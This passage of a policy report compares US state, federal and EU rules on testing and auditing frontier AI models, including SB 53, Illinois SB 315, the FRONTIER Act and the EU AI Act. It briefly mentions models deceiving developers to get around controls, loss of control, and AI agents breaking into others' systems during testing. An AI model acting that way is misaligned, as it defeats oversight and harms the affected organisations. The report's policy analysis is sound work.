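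### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit of a company's compliance. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent in California or New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a step from transparency to verification.

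The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

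The audit covers the Act's entire section on frameworks, including the reports at release and the rule against misleading statements. An auditor could therefore compare a published summary of test results with the records behind it. This may be the most useful part of the law, because outsiders reading a system card usually cannot make that comparison.

The auditor's report must say whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not, however, have to test the model or judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible. The Act also does not tie the audit to a release, so it may come months afterwards. Illinois therefore reaches only the weaker form of the fourth level of legal force.

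The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act seems to entitle state officials only to a redacted version too. It sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public report might not appear until late 2028 or 2029, assuming developers can find qualified auditors by then.

The delay also applies to the framework, which Illinois does not require a developer to write or follow until January 1, 2028. This matters little in practice for companies that already have to comply with SB 53. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires equivalent audits.

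### The first year of SB 53

Companies could meet much of SB 53 with documents they were already producing, such as system cards, although Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for the law. SB 53 changed the legal status of these documents. A misleading sentence about catastrophic risk in a system card used to put mainly the company's reputation at risk, or at most raise an issue under general consumer law, but it can now violate a statute that specifically covers such statements.

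The public can see little else because incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly anonymised summary of incidents for the legislature and the governor, but SB 53 required no official count during 2026.

The first count may be low even after a summer of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. SB 53 counts a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported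 deaths or injuries. The deception clause is probably the only one that would have required OpenAI to report it, and lawyers could argue over nearly every element of that clause. The definition was deliberately narrowed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, changes to the bill included limiting certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

By the end of September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had nevertheless opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reported that he was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*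 (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The lawsuit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and says its safety claims are deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal ground than SB 53 and offers a stronger remedy, because a court can order the defendant to end the hazard, while under SB 53 the Attorney General can seek only a fine for a breach of a framework. The case is therefore good evidence that California will pursue a frontier developer over what happens during testing, but weaker evidence that the framework duty itself can be enforced effectively.

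Critics had predicted that enforcement would depend on events like this. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. To make whistleblowing easier, SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. These measures still depend on an employee noticing the violation and being willing to report it.

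The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, is more favourable to the law. Its report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that can help the state decide what to require next. The report accepts the law's modest demands as a first step, as long as the evidence is good and someone can check it.

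Carnegie's report says both conditions need more work. It recommends that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also calls for a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. According to the report, decisions about how detailed frameworks are, which companies are covered and how incident reports are sorted will shape the law's effect for years. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

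Carnegie and ARI disagree less than their tone suggests, since both think SB 53 needs better verification. ARI sees this as a reason not to copy the law nationally, while Carnegie sees California's experience as useful evidence for a federal law.

### Why stronger bills failed

California's legislature had already passed a bill that went much further, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began and to build in the ability to shut a model down. Before release, developers would have had to assess the model's risks and apply reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release or use of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025).

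Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it did not address smaller developers, according to CIO Dive. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) write in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that critics also disliked the bill's new liability for harm caused by AI, its shutdown requirement, and its rule that cloud computing companies identify their customers. Newsom agreed with the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that California should not wait to act, and the state commissioned an expert report whose recommendations led to SB 53.

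Lawmakers also weakened SB 53 before passing it. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made companies' internal risk assessments confidential, according to the California State Assembly. Anthropic supported the bill. SB 53 only partly addresses the complaint about smaller developers, because it gives them light duties and its fines do not apply to them.

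In both California and New York, the legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and the governor got rid of it. Such a ban would have required someone to decide how much risk was reasonable before any harm had occurred, with few agreed tests to rely on. A duty to follow a published framework avoids that problem, since a court only has to compare what the company did with what it wrote. The largest companies also find such a duty much easier to accept, because they write the framework themselves.

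Even a modest bill can fail, as Utah's HB 286 did. Its sponsor, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, wanted large developers to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children, a requirement closer to SB 53 than to SB 1047. In February 2026, Axios reported that the White House had told Utah's Senate leadership it opposed the bill and considered it unfixable. Trump had signed an executive order discouraging state AI regulation two months earlier, and in Utah the objection came from the legislators' own party. Illinois's Democratic governor, JB Pritzker, had less reason to worry about the president's opposition. He justified signing SB 315 by pointing to the failure of Congress and the president to pass something similar, the Daily Herald reports.

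### Which states may act in 2027

California is the most likely to go further. In 2026 it passed two more laws that prepare for outside testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813 sets up a state framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. These laws help create a supply of assessors, but the state would need to impose a separate duty on frontier developers to use them before a release.

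On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom proposed requiring developers to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. His recommendations, which a group of outside experts helped prepare, would also have the state set baseline safety standards in place of the companies. Developers would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Another proposal would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

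A law like this would put California at the stronger form of the fourth level, in which outsiders test the models themselves. It would also cover the months of internal use that rules tied to deployment miss. The drafting would determine whether a failed test blocked a release, because a bill could require verification without requiring a good result before deployment. Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom was asking for independent checks and a way to shut models down, both of which were in that bill.

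These are recommendations for legislation (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*), so the legislature still has to write and pass a bill. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, which leaves the decision to a new governor. Wiener had predicted in February that the audit provisions dropped from SB 53 could return under Newsom's successor (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*).

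New York is the next most likely to act, since its new office can start writing rules as soon as the RAISE Act takes effect, though these would probably add disclosure requirements. Illinois has little reason to amend its law before the first audits. Utah's legislature meets again in January and could revive Fiefia's bill, but a similar bill would leave testing voluntary. The state bill most likely to require developers to let outsiders test a model before release in 2027 is whichever one California's legislature develops from Newsom's proposals.

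## The bills before the US Congress

As of December 2026, Congress had passed no law on testing frontier models, but its members had proposed a growing number of bills on the subject. The most complete is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

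The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split the draft up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes in January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

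### Three tiers of developer

Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies would have to publish a report by the day they release a model and notify the Commerce Department of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly compliance audit. Every three months, they would have to send the department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. Very large developers would also need an IVO.

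Much of this comes from state law, and the audit clause closely follows Illinois's. The federal fines could add up faster because each day counts as a separate violation. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so a company that ignored its own framework for a month could owe $30 million. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is also wider than California's, and includes any theft of model weights and any loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt. A developer in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face break-in would find it much harder to argue that it did not need to report.

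A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the law's enactment, whereas state law mostly leaves their content to the company. A cautious Under Secretary might require only that every framework include a passage on each topic in the bill, while an ambitious one might try to specify the danger thresholds. "Minimum requirements" could cover either, and companies would probably challenge the ambitious reading in court.

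The US Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction (an order to comply) as well as a fine. Since large developers must follow their frameworks, a court could in principle hold up a release that a company's framework ruled out, but only if the company had written such a rule or the Under Secretary had required one. As under SB 53, the company could also change a rule it had written itself and explain the change afterwards.

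### Verification without a veto

The IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

This standard permits a surprising amount of risk if it is read as a comparison of expected values. Suppose a model is expected to bring $300 billion in benefits and, with its safeguards, has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $200 billion, so the model meets the standard. At a 2% chance, the expected harm is $400 billion and the model fails. The standard also allows more expected harm from a model with larger expected benefits. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of two, so two competent IVOs could easily disagree about whether the same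 model passes.

An IVO would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommended corrections. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether it thought that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the IVO learned between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report that within seven days.

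The bill's list of violations for which a very large developer can be fined does not include failing to make a recommended correction. But the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap.

None of these steps has to happen before a release. An IVO that reports every six months might find that the developer has released two models since its last visit. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including just before a release, but the developer would not have to wait for the result. The report due on release day must contain the results of the company's risk assessments, but the bill specifies no result that would block a release. Large developers would need a current registration to operate, but it would not depend on test results, as in New York. The FRONTIER Act therefore belongs at the fourth level of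 legal force, independent evaluation or audit, and also includes an emergency power.

### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary decided there was no time.

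The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40. The provisional order would lapse on day 45, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order. The Secretary could then renew the final order every 90 days.

No court could review the provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. After that, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. could set the final order aside, and only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, judges can uphold a decision they would not have made themselves if the official's reasoning is sound. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. An order could cover training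 and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to a model before any customer had it.

The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the disaster itself could be years away. On a broad reading, a bad biology result in the laboratory would meet this definition. A court might well insist on something closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

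Section 8 would also become the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, the government could not lawfully have used export controls against Anthropic's models for that reason. It could still have used them for another stated reason, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreigners.

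### Rival proposals

Most of the alternatives are drafts or outlines. They differ mainly in who would run the tests and who, if anyone, could stop a release.

| Proposal | Stage | Main requirement | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Yearly audit; IVO for the largest developers | Independent evaluation or audit |
| AI Safety Board bill | Opponents blocked it in September | 45 days of access before release | Government access before release |
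| Senate duty-of-care draft | No published text | Design to prevent catastrophe; government may block some models | Testing duty unsettled; power to block |
| Anthropic's draft | Shown privately to lawmakers | Own tests and registered outside evaluators; a judge may halt a model | Independent evaluation or audit |
| OpenAI's proposal | Policy paper | CAISI evaluation before release, without a veto | Government access before release |
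| AI Threat Prevention Act | Campaigners' proposal | Independent tests before use or deployment; bans | Independent evaluation, plus bans |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | A working way to shut a model down | No testing duty; power to shut down |

OpenAI, which advocated licensing in 2023, now rejects a government veto. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

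That last rule makes the duty depend on CAISI's workload. If four companies submitted models in the same month and the agency could finish only two evaluations in time, the other two models could be released without one. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement is weakest when the agency is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI worries instead that a slow agency could hold up useful products indefinitely. A fixed extension would address most of that worry, since the company would still know the longest it might have to wait.

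Anthropic has asked for a stronger power but would give it to a judge. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. No other part of the government could do so. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and either threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

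Going to a judge first takes time that officials might not have. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the court reviews the decision weeks later. But going to a judge first would protect a company from an official with a grudge, an understandable concern for Anthropic after the June export controls. The draft seems narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June, which, as Khan describes it, would have let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in that framework, but a model can fail a test without posing an imminent danger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

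In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how far the blocking power would extend or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wants to require developers to work with government experts. The draft matters mostly because two leading Republicans were willing to discuss a power to block releases.

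The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, published its own bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on December 4. The bill would require independent safety testing before systems are "used or deployed" and ban the most dangerous ones outright. The word "used" means that testing would have to come before even internal use.

Other bills do not rely on testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company $20 million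 a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research and to access secured systems without authorisation. Existing models can do both to some degree, so the ban might apply to products already on sale, depending on how the bill combines the criteria.

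More bills are likely. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and has just won a seat in the House, wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for violations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another House bill in November.

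### The fight over preemption

Disputes over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, have delayed federal AI legislation more than any disagreement about testing. Full preemption displaces even state rules that are stricter than the federal ones, while floor preemption displaces only weaker rules.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Senate vote is weaker evidence of opposition to preemption than its margin suggests, because the moratorium would have frozen state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules.

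President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with laws the administration considered "onerous" from some federal broadband funding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot cancel state laws by order. Colorado, facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, replaced its AI Act with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the dispute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

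The June discussion draft paired preemption with federal duties for the first time. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, and so from requiring tests before release (Insurance Journal, 2026). The ban and the federal audit rules would have expired together unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

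The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, section 9(b), covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill does not define "new". If the word means duties beyond the federal ones, much of the existing state law might survive because it duplicates federal requirements, but if it means any duty created by state law, almost none would.

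Section 9 would also bar states from requiring outside certification before a model is released, or requiring developers to give evaluators access to a model. Governor Newsom's November proposal for independent testing in California would conflict with it.

The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules would cover more developers than its federal duties would. The duties begin at 10^26 training operations, a threshold the Under Secretary could raise but not lower, while the ban applies to developers of any AI model. A state therefore could not require disclosure about the catastrophic risks of a model trained with 10^25 operations, even though the Act would require nothing of its developer.

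States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, so California's public nuisance lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue. They could also protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. State attorneys general could sue under the federal Act, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold.

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that switches to floor preemption. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also require disclosure and audits related to recursive self-improvement.

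A federal floor is easier to apply to a single number than to a whole law. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, a state can keep a 24-hour deadline, but the federal deadline replaces California's 15-day one. A state might require reports within 24 hours but count only incidents that injure someone, which makes its law stricter on timing and narrower in coverage. Congress will have to specify in the final text whether courts compare laws clause by clause or as a whole.

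### The arguments for and against one national rulebook

The technology industry's main argument for federal preemption is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that it expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging what three similar frontier safety laws cost a few large companies.

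CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better case on conflicting rules. At a debate in December, he pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also records the reply of EPIC's director, Alan Butler, that Congress could match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts under ordinary law. The frontier safety laws contain few such conflicts so far, because a company can comply by following the strictest version of each rule. That would not work if two states required incompatible tests.

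OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* contends that testing frontier models takes technical skill, resources and access that no state can fully replicate. This is persuasive for tests that need classified information about weapons, but it gives less reason to displace state disclosure rules, which need little technical skill to enforce. Khan adds that if Congress displaces state law before federal tests and evaluators are ready, there will be a period with neither state law nor federal testing.

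State legislators object that Congress moves too slowly to be the only regulator. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that companies would use the freeze in court to attack other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill the White House helped to stop. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December debate. The objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because its preemption would be permanent. Yet Fiefia also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is a large concession to supporters of preemption, particularly on frontier models.

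MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, rejects preemption of state rules on either the development or the use of AI. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, warned that fifty different state laws would make the United States fall behind China. But only three states have frontier safety laws, and Chinese companies that sell models in those states would also have to comply if they met the thresholds.

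### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. A House majority is 218 seats, so Democrats can pass a bill there without Republican votes even if 41 of their members vote against it.

The Senate is harder because opponents can use a filibuster to prevent a final vote. Ending one takes 60 votes, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which at full attendance is 67 senators and 290 representatives. A united Democratic party would then need 11 Republican senators (a quarter of them) and 31 House Republicans (about 18%).

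Democrats could abolish the Senate filibuster with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill. This Congress ends in January 2029, a few days before his term does, so a bill can be enacted only if he signs it, he lets it become law unsigned, or Congress overrides his veto.

Supporters could also attach the safety rules to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Congress overrode his veto of one such bill in January 2021. That bill covered military pay and weapons as well as the provisions Trump disliked, which helps explain why so many Republicans voted to override.

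Democrats are also divided. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of their House commission on AI, including Lieu, said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, while Trahan wants to regulate the companies trying to build it. Committee leaders are also competing over who writes AI bills, and some have lobbied against a special House panel that would take the subject away from them.

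### What the president, the public and the companies want

Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces". In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which sounds much more like a disclosure law than a power to block releases. However, Trump has not ruled out legislation, and the September accord with six companies left room for future rules.

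Public opinion favours regulation. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. Hendrix cites an earlier Annenberg survey in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The Republican figure matters more because the votes the bills still need have to come from Republicans.

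An exit poll found that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters in the midterms. The question combined worries about dangerous models, electricity bills and building sites. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, so a new member of Congress could reasonably conclude that voters want data centres dealt with first. Neither the poll nor the local measures covered whether a model should have to pass a test before release, so they are poor evidence of how much legal force voters want such tests to have.

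Campaigners are trying to turn general unease into support for stronger measures. A group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in December to halt all frontier development, with a budget of at least $1 million. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants incident reports to be compulsory and the government to be able to stop the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that there was "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

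Any deal has to reconcile two groups that want opposite things from preemption. OpenAI accepts mandatory federal evaluation and wants federal law to override state frontier safety laws in return. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, although the company wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passes a strong law. Floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum and lets states keep stricter rules, makes a bill easier for Democrats to support but removes the main benefit that companies and Republicans expected from it. Schruers's members would still face stricter state rules, in addition to the federal ones.

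Congress could compromise by replacing each state requirement only when its federal equivalent starts operating. California's reporting rule would end when the federal reporting system opened, and Illinois's audit requirement would end when federal audits began. This would avoid the gap Khan warns about and still eventually give companies a single set of rules. States could also keep experimenting with outside tests before release, at least until Congress created a federal version.

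The parts of the FRONTIER Act most likely to survive such a negotiation are those that both companies and safety advocates accept. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, says the large developers and their critics already agree on some aspects of disclosure and third-party auditing. A requirement to pass a test before release has no comparable support among the companies.

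## The European Union's evaluation duties and their enforcement

The European Union already has a law that requires developers to evaluate frontier models, while Congress has so far failed to pass one. The law, the AI Act, entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and a year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them with fines.

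The Act has two sets of rules. One covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and requires the developers of the most capable ones to evaluate them. The other covers "high-risk" AI systems, which are defined mostly by their use, such as ranking job applicants. From December 2027, a company will have to complete an assessment before it can sell a high-risk system.

### Which models carry systemic risk

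The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also add a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects within a few months.

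The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out lighter duties for developers of smaller models. They must document how they tested a model and what they found, and give this to the Commission's AI Office on request, but they don't have to test for any particular danger. Most open models are exempt even from this documentation. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so a large open model from a Chinese company falls under the full EU duties if the company supplies it commercially in Europe, even free of charge.

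### What developers have to evaluate

Article 55 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)), gives developers of systemic-risk models four duties. They must evaluate the model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents, and they must protect the model and its hardware against attack.

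Article 55 does not list the tests or say when to run them. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act, calls for evaluation particularly before a model first goes on the market. Developers turn for details to the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models.

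A company that signs starts by identifying the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model might create. The EU list is wider than the three American states' definition of catastrophic risk, which does not include manipulation.

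The company then evaluates the model against specific scenarios for each risk. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes the Code as requiring high scientific rigour and tests that match how people will actually use the model. If a company plans to sell a coding agent with internet access, for example, testing it only as a chatbot would not be enough. During development the company can run lighter tests, such as automated ones, to help determine whether the model needs more extensive evaluation. The company must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

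Finally, the company compares the results with its own written criteria for acceptable risk. Under the Code, it may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withhold it. The Code requires measurable risk tiers but lets the company decide which of them are unacceptable. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving too little guidance on putting these requirements into practice.

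### When a company can skip outside evaluators

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry on the Code, describes two exemptions. A company can skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply, based partly on comparable benchmark scores, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company should start searching early, and it must treat the missing outside tests as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

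The "similarly safe" exemption is useful for a minor update, or for a company catching up with its own earlier models. It should rarely help with a model clearly more capable than any before it, since no comparable model exists. The exemption for developers who search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one could cover many more cases, because few organisations can do these evaluations. In a busy month, several developers could honestly report that every qualified evaluator was unavailable.

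The first draft of the Code went a little further towards government testing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes the draft as asking for enough independent expert testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office" and suitable third parties. The final Code relies on outside evaluators that the company appoints, and their findings inform the company's decision but do not bind it.

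### The report to the AI Office

The company writes up its risk assessment, tests and safeguards in a Safety and Security Model Report. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, describes this report as due before the model goes on the market. Under the Code, however, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office therefore may not see the complete evidence until customers have been using the model for three weeks.

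Unlike California's public summaries, the report that a company sends to the EU's AI Office is largely unredacted and must justify the decision to release the model. The AI Office therefore receives more information than the public does, but the company does not have to wait for its reply before releasing it.

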